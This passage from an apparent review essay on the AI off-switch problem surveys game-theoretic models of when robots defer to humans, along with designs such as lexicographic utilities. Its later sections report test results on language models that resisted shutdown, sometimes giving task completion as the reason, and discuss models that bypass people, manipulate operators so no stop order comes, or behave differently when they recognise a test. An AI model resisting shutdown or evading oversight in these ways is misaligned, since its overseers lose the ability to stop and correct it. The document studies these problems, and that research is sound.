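Garber and colleagues prove a general rule behind this. If one player's information adds nothing to what the other already knows, the better-informed player can make every decision without any loss. A robot can therefore always defer to a human who knows at least as much as it does, even if neither knows everything. But it never needs to defer to a human who knows nothing beyond what the robot knows. In the original off-switch game, the robot can always defer because the human knows her own utility and the robot has no private information. A powerful AI with more sensors and faster computation than its supervisors will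 probably know things they don't.

### Telling the human more, or the robot less

Garber and colleagues prove that giving either player more information never lowers the best payoff the two can reach together. But they also show that giving the human more information, or the robot less, can make the robot ask less often. These results don't support a general rule of giving the human more information and the robot less.

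Their example of the first effect has three versions of the operating system and two types of code, all equally likely:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version number. She approves the code on version 2.0 and refuses it on the other two versions, where it is worth −0.75 on average. The robot's best policy is to ask her about both types of code, which gives an average payoff of 1.

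If she sees the full number, she also approves the code on 1.1, because it is worth 0.5 there on average. Approving is right for code B but wrong for code A. Asking about code A is now worth only 1/3, while running it without asking is worth 2/3, so the robot runs it. The average payoff rises to 1.33, but the robot now asks half the time instead of always.

The other example bears directly on tuning, since limiting what a robot can see is one way to make it more uncertain. A robot offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code and sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and knows which she is. The robot sees whether there are few, some or many bugs, also with equal probability:

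| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

A robot that can tell all three cases apart asks when there are few or some bugs, and acts without asking when there are many, since that helps everybody. A robot that cannot tell "some" from "many" asks only when there are few. When there are some or many, acting is worth 2 on average and asking is worth 1.75, because an expert would refuse and lose the benefit of fixing many bugs. The less informed robot asks half as often, and the average payoff falls from 1.83 to 1.67.

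Communication can backfire too, if the robot can't say enough. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the robot sees one of three things, two of them rare. A robot with no means of sending a message always asks. If it can send one of two messages, it uses them to tell the human which rare thing it has seen, and acts on the common one without asking. With three messages it can explain itself fully and always ask again. The rare cases can be as rare as one likes, so one extra message can turn a robot that always asks into one that almost never does. (With the payoffs printed in the paper, the robot with two messages does equally well by always asking, but a small increase in one payoff breaks the tie.)

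A robot that asks the human less often does not always bypass the human more often. In another of the paper's games, the human can send the robot one of two messages before it moves. With the message, the robot asks 40 per cent of the time and acts without asking 20 per cent of the time. Without it, the robot asks only 20 per cent of the time, but it never acts without asking and switches itself off instead.

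Some of this behaviour depends on the human and the robot coordinating their strategies. For instance, if the robot asks only about modern code, the human can infer from being asked that the code is modern. People may not think that far ahead, and finding the best pair of strategies is computationally hard in general. Garber and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis with a human who makes no such inferences. Giving her more information, or the robot less, can still make the robot ask less often. Extra information for her can even lower the payoff, in one example from 1/2 to 1/3, which would give the robot a reason to keep her less informed.

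In the games where both players choose the best joint strategy, bypassing the human raises her expected payoff. Garber and colleagues say there may still be reason to object, because the payoff is only what the players maximise and may leave out things that people care about. They leave open how often situations like their examples occur in practice. The examples do show that when both sides have private information, greater uncertainty can make the robot either more or less deferential, so a designer would need to know what information each side has before adjusting a prior.

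### When the robot can try again

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave study a robot that has more than one task. Their game lasts 100 rounds. In each round the robot can take action a, worth −1, or action b, worth 1, but only the human knows these values. The robot can also pause, which does nothing in the current round but leaves it on for the next.

Suppose the robot proposes a in the first round and the human orders it to shut down, from which it correctly concludes that a is not worth doing. In a game with one round, it would then have no reason to stay on. With 99 rounds left, it could pause, propose b in the next round and, if she approves, earn up to 99. If it thinks b is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per round, pausing is worth 49.5 on average and shutting down is worth 0, so it ignores the order.

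The human would be pleased with the result because b is good for her. She ordered a shutdown only because she had no other way to refuse a in the game. Freedman and Gleave therefore add a third answer, "wait", which means that the robot should drop the proposal but stay on. She can now say "wait" if some other action is worth doing and order a shutdown only if none is. The robot can then infer from a shutdown order that b is no good either, so it has nothing to gain by staying on.

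This repair is fairly delicate. A robot that stays on and pauses for the remaining rounds also earns 0, so it is indifferent between idling and shutting down. To obey a shutdown order, it must also trust the human to choose correctly between "wait" and "shut down". Suppose b is equally likely to be good or bad, and that when it is good she mistakenly orders a shutdown 1 per cent of the time instead of saying "wait". After a shutdown order, the robot gives b about a 1 per cent chance of being good. With 99 rounds left, finding out whether b is good is worth about 1, so the robot stays on. The same error rate would hardly matter in a single round, but here a mistaken shutdown loses the payoff from all the later rounds, while asking again loses nothing.

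More reward uncertainty makes this problem worse. If the robot's beliefs about b form a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the chance to ask about b and use the answer for 99 rounds is worth about 40σ, so doubling σ doubles the robot's incentive to stay on. A designer could shrink this incentive, but not remove it, by making the robot pessimistic about everything it has not yet tried. Even if the mean is three standard deviations below zero, staying on is still worth about 0.04σ. A robot with such beliefs would also have little reason to offer b.

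The designer could instead have the robot believe that staying on after a shutdown order is dangerous. Without a "wait" answer, the expected harm would have to exceed 49.5. With that answer and a 1 per cent error rate, an expected harm of a little over 1 would be enough. A better set of answers therefore greatly reduces the change needed in the prior, so a modest adjustment could suffice.

### When asking has a cost

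People need time to read and consider a proposal, and the robot has to wait. If each question reduces utility by c, the robot asks only when Δ is greater than c. If Alice never errs, the robot would therefore accept a loss of up to 8 in Russell's hotel example but only up to 0.5 in Neth's. The limit in Neth's example falls to 0.09 if she errs 1 per cent of the time.

Freedman and Gleave point out that the burden of these questions adds up over many rounds. Suppose a household robot performs 500 small actions a day, each with an expected loss L of 0.01, and each question imposes a burden of 0.05. Asking about every action would prevent 5 units of harm a day but impose a burden of 25, so the robot asks about none of them. Most owners would approve, since an assistant that sought permission before touching each couch cushion would be, in Freedman and Gleave's words, "practically useless".

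Unfortunately, the same rule applies to rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 10,000 also gives an L of 0.01, so the robot would not ask about that either.

The burden of asking questions also limits how far an AI can rely on people approving only small, simple steps. A commenter on the post doubts that people can safely judge small steps anyway. If an AI asked them to approve the individual bits it sent over an internet connection, they would have no idea what they were agreeing to. The lead author shares this worry and adds that nobody knows a general way to choose the right scale. "Make paperclips" could equally mean "build and run a paperclip factory" or "bend this piece of wire".

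Retuning the prior works better for cost than for the other two changes. Suppose the robot expects its action to be worth 1, its accurate σ is also 1, and the human never errs. Δ is then 0.08. If a question costs 0.1, raising σ to about 1.07 is enough to make the robot ask. If it costs 0.5, σ has to be about 2.3. But the true value of the answer is still only 0.08, so the robot loses about 0.02 on each question in the first case and 0.42 in the second. The designer would get deference by making the robot ask questions that are not worth asking, which may be acceptable for important decisions but not for trivial ones.

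A robot that is already certain has no such margin. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove this in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, where the human first sends the robot some of her preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes she likes better. Those messages cost the same whatever the robot does next, but deferring requires another message. If messages are free, a robot that is certain is indifferent about deferring to a rational human. If they cost anything, deferring is strictly worse, so the robot never defers, however rational she is.

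In Benavoli and colleagues' model, an uncertain robot defers to the human only if the expected benefit of her answer covers the cost of the extra message. Comparisons between recipes show which one she prefers but not by how much on any absolute scale, so they set the cost in proportion to the value of what she already has. They conclude that a human who wants to keep the off switch "should not penalise messaging". This is sensible advice about a penalty written into the robot's reward, but questions would still take time. If the designer hid that time from the robot, it would go back to asking about every cushion.

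They also treat any failure to defer as disabling the switch, which seems too strong here. A robot that skips a question to save time may still allow itself to be interrupted, like the assistant that picks up a mug without asking but would shut off if told to.

Two later models treat the cost of interaction as part of a larger problem. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses whether to act or ask in each of many situations, while the human chooses whether to oversee it. The off-switch game is the special case with one decision, a human who always oversees, and only two possible answers. The AI's reason to ask comes from rewards it learns during the game, not from a prior over what the human wants. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds private information on both sides. Only the human knows her reward, and only the AI knows something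 that determines how good its proposals are. The paper derives an exact rule for when the AI should defer in a single decision, but leaves open the case where decisions have lasting effects.

### More than one robot

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop) studies what happens when a second agent affects the outcome. A robot has two moves and can also ask a human to choose between them. The human picks the better move with probability p.

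In one version, the robot defends a computer network against an attacker, and the human sees the attacker's move before she answers. The robot should ask her under the same condition as in the case of a single robot and a human with a fixed error rate. G and L now measure how much better or worse one defence is than the other, averaged over what the robot expects the attacker to do, and ε is 1 − p. Retuning therefore works much as it did before.

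Two robots under one human supervisor are harder to tune. If neither robot's best move depends on what the other does, both ask the human within some range of beliefs and error rates, as one would expect. But if the robots think they may be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each one's best move depends on the other's, then in some ranges a robot asks more often as the human becomes less rational. A designer who made the robots trust people more could therefore cause them to defer less.

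Dable-Heath and colleagues still find settings at which both robots ask, so a suitable prior can exist. But the designer has to calculate it for the particular game, and the calculation can require an impractical amount of computation as the numbers of agents and moves grow. They also suggest that robots that keep learning might "learn their way" out of the safe range.

### How much harm the failures would do

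Freedman and Gleave suggest that some of these failures may be mild. The robots in their examples mostly pause for more information or fall back on cautious behaviour, and are unlikely to carry out the proposal the human refused. In the 100-round game, the robot ignores the order to shut down but never takes action a. They propose treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, and ask researchers to define an approximate version and work out how much harm it would allow.

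The commenter who objected to small steps agrees that such a spectrum exists, but doubts that agents in assistance games belong near the corrigible end. Such an agent lets people correct its beliefs about what they want, but people may also need to correct how it forms those beliefs. The lead author replies that the claim covers only some of the behaviour in the post, such as pausing after a shutdown order, not assistance games as a whole.

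Pausing does little harm if the human objected only to the proposal. But if she wanted the robot off because its battery was overheating, a robot that stays on to suggest something else has failed to shut down when it needed to. The 100-round game cannot represent this case, because a paused robot does no harm in that game.

Private information leads to a different kind of failure, in which the robot acts before anybody can object. In the file-deletion game, running legacy code without asking loses at most 1, but multiplying every payoff by 1,000 would raise that loss to 1,000 without changing either player's choices. A robot that acts without asking only to save time does less damage if people can interrupt it, as they can when it is moving a mug but not once it has sent an email.

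## Learning the uncertainty from data

In all the off-switch models, the robot starts with a prior and a model of the human that somebody has written as formulas. Most AI systems learn from data instead. In such a system, σ and β would have to come from training, and a designer could change them only through the learning method and the examples.

### Learning a taste for risotto

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* shows how a robot could get its uncertainty about U from a person's choices. Benavoli and colleagues imagine a woman who likes risotto. Only the amount of butter varies, and it can take any value from 1 to 9. The robot cannot observe how much she would enjoy each version, but it knows some of her choices between butter levels, such as 6.5 over 3.5 and 7 over 5.

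The robot's prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. Each curve is one way the human's enjoyment might depend on the butter. The designer sets how far the curves tend to rise and fall, and how quickly they bend. Each choice the human makes then rules out the curves inconsistent with it or, if she sometimes errs, makes them less probable. The curves that remain after 30 choices lie much closer together than those left after eight.

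The robot then considers replacing her usual recipe with a new one. It can make the new recipe at once, do nothing, or defer to her. Let U be the new recipe's utility minus the usual one's. The curves give the robot a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for U.

Suppose μ is 1, and she misjudges each recipe by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The formulas in the paper then give these values:

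| σ | Incentive to defer (Δ) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 | Makes the new recipe |
| 1 | −0.09 | Makes the new recipe |
| 2 | +0.26 | Defers |

The robot defers once σ is above about 1.3. The original off-switch game has the same pattern, but here σ depends on the recipe. Suppose each point on the curves has a standard deviation of 2, and the curves typically bend over a distance of 2 units of butter. Before she has made any choices, the robot's σ for a recipe 0.2 units away from the usual one is only 0.2, because no plausible curve changes much over that distance. For a recipe 6 units away, σ is 2.8. So the robot is automatically more uncertain about recipes further from the usual one.

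### Four ways to approximate the posterior

Calculating the exact posterior is expensive, so Benavoli and colleagues tested whether cheaper approximations would change the robot's decision. They ran 1,000 simulations. In each one, they drew a utility function from a Gaussian process, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and had the robot choose between acting, deferring and doing nothing. They compared four methods, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

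- **Single best estimate.** The robot keeps only the most probable curve and discards the rest. The paper treats this as equivalent to an ordinary neural network.
- **Laplace approximation.** The robot takes the most probable curve and adds a bell-shaped spread around it.
- **Expectation propagation.** The robot fits a bell-shaped distribution to the mean and spread of the true posterior.
- **Sampling.** The robot draws samples from the true, lopsided posterior.

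The robot that kept a single best estimate never deferred. The other three made similar decisions to one another, and sampling came closest to the ideal. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that it is better to be approximately right about uncertainty than to ignore it.

The paper's theorem on uncertainty already implied the result for the single estimate. The more useful finding is that a crude approximation did nearly as well as one that required much more computation. But the simulated tastes came from the same kind of Gaussian process that the robot assumed, so the experiment does not show how the methods compare if the prior is wrong.

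A later version of the work, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, specifies that the result is an objection to models that make point predictions. A neural network that instead outputs probabilities over what a person wants could still give a robot a reason to defer.

### Whether a prior can favour deferring

Benavoli and colleagues end by asking whether designers could use what they know about human utility to build priors that "inherently favour deferring to humans", an open question close to the tuning proposal. They think such priors would matter most when the stakes are high.

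One way to try this is to use a Gaussian process. Its estimate returns to an average set by the designer when a recipe is very different from anything the robot has evidence about. If the designer set that average below the value of the usual recipe, the robot would expect any unfamiliar recipe to be a mistake. It would never make an unfamiliar recipe without asking, although it might do nothing instead of asking.

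How quickly the curves bend determines how far one approval carries over to other plans. The example of a catastrophe attached to a single hotel booking left this unspecified. Suppose the robot expects every untried recipe to be 1 point worse than the usual one, and then learns that one new recipe is 2 points better. If the curves bend over 2 units of butter, the robot will expect any recipe within about 3 units of the new one to beat the usual one, and it could have a reason to bypass her only within that range. If the designer halves the bending distance, the range halves too, so the robot has to ask about more recipes and learns less from each answer.

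This works only if plans that look similar to the robot really are similar. The designer would still have to know which features matter, as with the shopping robot that did not know about nuts. Any answer to Benavoli and colleagues' question has this limitation, because plans have to be described in some terms before a prior can make the robot cautious about them.

### How forced choices make people look unreliable

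The robot can also learn its model of the human from data, and the way people collect the data can distort the model. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers a person who cannot rank two options because each is better in a different respect. If she has to pick one, she may not pick the same one every time. A robot that assumes she always has a preference will interpret the reversals as errors.

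Suppose Alice judges 80 per cent of pairs perfectly and cannot rank the other 20 per cent. If she has to choose anyway and picks at random, she will contradict any fixed ranking of those pairs half the time, so her error rate will appear to be 10 per cent. In Neth's version of the hotel example, Rob stops asking Alice when her error rate reaches 1.2 per cent. He would therefore bypass her because of a flaw in the questionnaire, even if she would make no mistake about the hotel.

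The paper's remedy is to let people say that they cannot choose, and to use a model of preferences that allows for this. This matters in practice because developers who train language models on human preferences usually require raters to pick one of two answers.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, from 2017, gets its uncertainty from a different kind of data, the reward function that a designer has written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the link between that function and her true reward as

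P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written function produces in the training environment. (Here a high β means a careful designer, the reverse of its meaning in the off-switch game.) The robot combines this with a prior over true rewards. In one approximation, it acts as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that the written function produces in training.

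In a training environment without lava, V does not depend on the value of lava, so the robot's beliefs about lava stay as wide as its prior.

Suppose a shortcut across lava saves four steps, worth 1 each, and the designer's function leaves the value of lava at 0. A robot that takes the function literally is certain that the shortcut is worth 4. A robot using inverse reward design might think that lava is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 10. The shortcut is still worth 4 on average, but its value now ranges from −6 to 14, so G is 4.9 and L is 0.9. The literal robot has no reason to ask anyone who might err, but the uncertain robot will ask anyone who is wrong less than about 16 per cent of the time.

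The result still depends on the prior, however. If the prior had limited the value of lava to between −1 and 1, the shortcut would always have looked good and the robot would have had no reason to ask.

The robot in the 2017 paper had no person to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it in a grid world where the training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass and the test map was 5 per cent lava. A robot that maximised its average reward would have crossed the lava, so they had it plan for the worst case among the reward functions it considered plausible. In the simpler versions, the robot had a sensor reading for lava that the designer had not thought about. In the harder ones, it had only 50 raw measurements of each square, and nothing in its program identified lava.

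The cautious robot entered the lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also did better when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training began to give different readings. All the methods did worse when the robot first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target and planned from those labels, because it could then mistake lava for the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several limitations. The cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, so it would stay away from a giant pot of gold. The method needs a prior that gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. It also assumes that designers make random errors, but real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. The researchers expected that asking the designer further questions would be essential.

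Later work extended the method but still relied on a prior. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the robot has a prior over true rewards and can feasibly approximate the posterior. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously, such as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions. The designer must still choose both the prior and the degree of caution.

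### Solving a large assistance game

Earlier researchers had solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, approximately solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In their game, a person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without being told what the house should look like. Both receive a point for each correct change to the blocks and lose one for each incorrect change.

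A standard learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, the assistant was usually wrong about where to put blocks, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting what the person wants from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each location and predicts the person's next moves. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, much as a chess program does.

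With this method, the assistant built about 27 per cent of the house and cut a simulated person's building actions from about 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other excess blocks.

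The assistant's prior came from a collection of houses. To make the prior more uncertain, a designer would have to add different houses to the collection instead of increasing a number. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant on houses it had not seen, but these came from the same collection, so the results are weak evidence of how it would act with a person who wants something quite different.

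They also compared eight human models with recordings of real players. Two of the models assumed that people pursue their goals almost optimally, and one of these approximated the noisily rational human. Both predicted players' actions far worse than models that learned from the recordings. The most useful model combined imitation with planning. This suggests that a designer who wants an accurate human model may have to give up having a single β to adjust.

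AssistanceZero did not test shutdown. The assistant had no off switch, and the researchers measured only how much it helped. When they tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, they noted a related danger, that it might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

More recent theory has also concentrated on solving the games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn nearly optimal strategies over repeated interactions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a class of games in which the human's first action can reveal her goal completely. Learning the goal makes the assistant more useful, but it also removes the uncertainty that would have given it a reason to defer.

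### What language models have in place of a prior

Current language models have no explicit prior over human utility that a designer could set. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains them to give answers that score highly on a learned reward model. A model may still learn something about how unsure it should be about a user's wishes, but no parameter corresponds to σ.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this kind of training discourages uncertainty. Raters usually judge one answer at a time, so a confident guess tends to score better than a clarifying question. They suggest training language models in an assistance game instead. The goals would come from a large set of written task descriptions, which would serve as the prior, as the houses did in Minecraft. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task had succeeded.

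Developers can also add explicit beliefs to an existing model while it is running. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, do this with a system called REVOIR:

1. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far.
2. The system simulates how the user would answer a question in each case, and how much better it could then do the task.
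3. It asks the question only if the expected improvement is greater than the burden on the user.

In planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of simulated users' preferences. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they had more time to reason, which suggests that more capable models won't necessarily defer more.

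A designer could adjust REVOIR by adding a possibility that the user would hate the proposed action, or by lowering the burden assigned to questions. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that they may lack a trustworthy prior, or a reliable estimate of how likely a user is to say something given what she wants. The probabilities that language models assign to text can change with typing errors or sentence length, so the system has a model score the possibilities in words. The researchers tested whether the system asks useful questions, but not whether it accepts shutdown.

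### Whether language models comply with shutdown

Researchers have tested this directly. Their experiments measure behaviour without estimating anything like σ or β, so they cannot confirm or refute the off-switch theorems. They do show how models behave when given no explicit prior.

In early tests, Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of stop commands, reports that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow it. Later results vary widely. In a small study, *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), none of 40 agents running on two OpenAI models stopped when told to halt midway through a task, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

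In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test. They inserted requests to stop at many points in records of software work, using six wordings, and gave the models a way to check that a request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 trials, the seven models failed to follow 0.8 per cent of requests on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent on conversations with real developers.

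The researchers also ran a smaller test without the check. In a separate experiment, they hid unauthorised requests to stop in the data the models were reading, where the right response was to carry on. The table gives results for the set of tasks with the highest rate of non-compliance:

| Model | Did not stop, with a check | Did not stop, without a check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
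| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

In terms of the off-switch game, a check lowers the chance that "stop" is a misleading signal, so the theory would predict that models comply more often when they have one. Six of the seven models did, but this is weak evidence for the theory because the version with a check also gave them clearer instructions and an explicit way to stop, either of which could explain the improvement.

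In the conversations with real developers, about 61 per cent of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about its source was not the only obstacle. Some models gave finishing the task as their reason. This may not be the real cause, but it is closer to the coffee robot's reason for resisting shutdown than to a judgement that the human had made a mistake.

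Explicitly instructing a model to allow shutdown can make it much less likely to resist. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the Chinese safety group Fangcun AI found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash prevented its own shutdown in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the instructions told it to allow shutdown, it prevented shutdown in 2 per cent. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that another DeepSeek model avoided shutdown in 40 per cent of relevant cases without additional guardrails and 12 per cent with them.

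These figures are hard to compare because the tests measure different behaviours. The two DeepSeek tests examined whether a model would leave a shutdown mechanism working, while Biyani and colleagues tested whether it would obey a request it had already received. They point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never making a request would count as fully compliant in their test.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Concordia AI found that the DeepSeek model often recognised its shutdown test as an evaluation, and advises caution in interpreting the result. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models judge how much their transcripts looked like tests. The models rated the transcripts based on real developers' conversations as no more test-like than transcripts of ordinary use, but easily recognised the others as tests. A low rate of non-compliance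 in an obvious test may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would behave in real use.

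## Designs that do not rely on the prior

An instruction to allow shutdown can make a language model resist less, although it gives the model no information about what people want. Several researchers have looked for more dependable designs that build shutdown into an agent's goals or how it makes decisions. If such a design works, the agent stays open to shutdown even when its prior, its model of people or its reward function is wrong.

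### What shutdown has to achieve

An agent that obeys every order to stop can still do great harm, for instance by making sure that nobody gives the order. Carey and Everitt therefore set three conditions:

1. Obedience: the agent, along with any helpers it has created, shuts down whenever the human asks.
2. Vigilance: she asks whenever, on the information she has, letting the agent continue would be worse than shutting it down.
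3. Caution: shutting the agent down leaves her with an expected utility of at least 0.

An agent that meets all three never makes her worse off on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, she asks the agent to stop and it does. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which is worth 0 or more.

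The third condition is needed because an agent can meet the first two and still do harm. Suppose an agent runs an electricity network so badly that it causes a loss of 60, but has arranged things so that switching it off would cause a loss of 100. A vigilant human leaves it on because that causes the smaller loss, and the agent has never disobeyed her.

The robot in the off-switch game aims at what Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. A shutdown-aligned agent shuts down whenever it needs to, whether or not anybody asks. In their example, a chatbot that has worked out what its user really values could achieve this by manipulating her and then doing the opposite of what she says. She would get the right outcome every time, but if she came to care only about being obeyed, she would be better off with the chatbot switched off. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent must be obedient and ensure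 the user's vigilance to guarantee that she is no worse off than under shutdown after any change of mind that doesn't make her less vigilant.

Uncertainty can make a shutdown-aligned agent follow orders to shut down. Carey and Everitt prove this for a cautious agent that controls its own shutdown, does not always shut down, and leaves some chance that a person who orders a shutdown is right. However, they define shutdown alignment as never staying on when shutdown is needed, so even a one-in-a-million chance that it is needed forces the agent to stop. Rob maximises expected utility and would weigh that chance against the value of the booking.

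Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that pursues any task subject to the three conditions. It is sound but hard to use, because vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility, and a designer who could specify that utility would have much less need for an off switch. Obedience is not defined in terms of it, but someone still has to define what shutdown means for a system that has delegated its work to other agents. Most of the designs below secure obedience fairly directly and approximate the other two conditions.

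### Why a finite weight on obeying is not enough

The most direct approach is to reward the robot for following shutdown instructions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows that the reward has to depend on the instruction, because a robot that prefers being on regardless of the instruction will prevent its shutdown, and one that prefers being off will cause it. If the training data omit the human's instructions, the robot learns whichever preference is more common in the data. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise designers to specify this part of the utility by hand and let the robot learn only the part about its tasks.

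Even then, the reward for following the instruction needs a size. Imagine a household robot with several tasks left, each worth 3, when its owner tells it to shut down. It can obey and collect a bonus, or ignore her and finish the tasks:

| Tasks left | Value of finishing them | Bonus of 10 | Bonus of 1,000 | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| 4 | 12 | Ignores her | Obeys | Obeys |
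| 400 | 1,200 | Ignores her | Ignores her | Obeys |

A larger bonus postpones the problem, but enough tasks will together be worth more than any finite bonus. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless. When its owner wants it on, cleaning the kitchen would be worth infinity plus 3 and watering the plants infinity plus 2. Both equal infinity, so the robot could not tell which was better.

Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic utility as the solution. The robot first compares options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and considers the tasks only to break a tie. Obeying with no tasks done, written (1, 0), beats disobeying with 400 tasks done, written (0, 1200). Among options that follow the instruction, (1, 3) beats (1, 2), so the robot still cleans the kitchen first.

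Strict rankings have a well-known problem with small risks. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive out for coffee. Benavoli and colleagues reply that a shutdown instruction is much clearer than a moral rule, and that people can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by keeping a pilot on board in case the autopilot switches off.

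This addresses the worry about vague rules better than the worry about risk. If noise in the kitchen gives the robot a one-in-a-million chance of missing an order there, a strict ranking by the probability of obeying keeps it out of the kitchen for ever. The designer could tell it to ignore differences that small, but a thousand such differences add up to a risk of 0.1 per cent. The paper's model avoids the issue because the robot already knows the instruction and chooses directly whether to follow it.

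The same feature of the model causes a second problem. The robot scores (1, 0) if it obeys an order, but (1, 3) if it receives no order and cleans the kitchen. Obedience is ranked first, but both outcomes score the same on it, so the robot will try to distract its owner if it can influence whether she gives the order.

Telling a language model to prioritise shutdown does not guarantee that it will. In tests by Schlatter and colleagues, as Thorstad reports, Grok 4 still resisted shutdown 2 per cent of the time when told that it "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Most models also resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's messages. Benavoli and colleagues leave the question of how to implement a lexicographic utility to future work.

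### Five ranked goals

Nayebi closes the gap about influence by ranking more than one goal above the task. In order, the agent should:

1. defer to the human;
2. keep the switch working;
3. say only true things;
4. avoid actions with irreversible effects;
5. do the task.

This combination is a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights, although Nayebi calls it lexicographic. Finite weights can work because the task's value has an upper limit, B.

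For example, let B be 10 and suppose every irreversible action incurs a penalty of at least 0.5. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The first goal scores +1 for deferring and −1 for bypassing the human or switching off unasked, so failing to defer loses 2 × 73 = 146. By not deferring, the agent could gain at most 84 from the third goal, 41 from the fourth and 20 from the task, for a total of 145. It can gain nothing from the second goal, because deferring already leaves the switch intact.

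Nayebi proves that in a single round such an agent always defers, whatever it believes about the human's reliability and whatever private information each side has. The limit on the task's value also protects against errors in estimating that value. Carey's faulty cleaning robot gave the solvent a possible value of 54, but with a limit of 10 the overestimate could not have outweighed the value of deferring.

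Benavoli and colleagues' objection still applies if the limit covers each task separately and the gains add up across tasks, because B has to cover everything the agent could gain by disobeying. Nayebi extends the result to many steps for an agent that discounts the future, which keeps the total finite. If each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, the total is at most 100 times the maximum value of a single step.

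This agent also defers when it shouldn't. It would let the toddler in the driverless car switch it off, and a household robot built this way would ask about each of its 500 small actions a day. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, always asking does worse than sometimes acting alone, unless the robot can tell the human which kind of code it has. Nayebi's agent can send such messages, so the loss from always asking depends on how well it can tell the human what it knows.

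Deferring doesn't guarantee a good result either. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are independent, since an agent may defer faithfully to someone who approves harmful plans. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt define them. The third goal, truthfulness, helps with vigilance only a little, because an agent can meet it by staying silent.

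A real agent would have to learn these goals from data. Nayebi shows that small errors lead to a small probability of failure. With the weights above and perfect planning, an error of up to 0.01 in the agent's total score allows failures up to 12 per cent of the time, and widening the gaps would lower that figure. A sign error in the first goal would be a large error, because the agent would then prefer bypassing people to anything else. The designer therefore no longer needs a correct prior over human utility, but must still get the top goals right.

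### Scoring actions as if the agent could refuse

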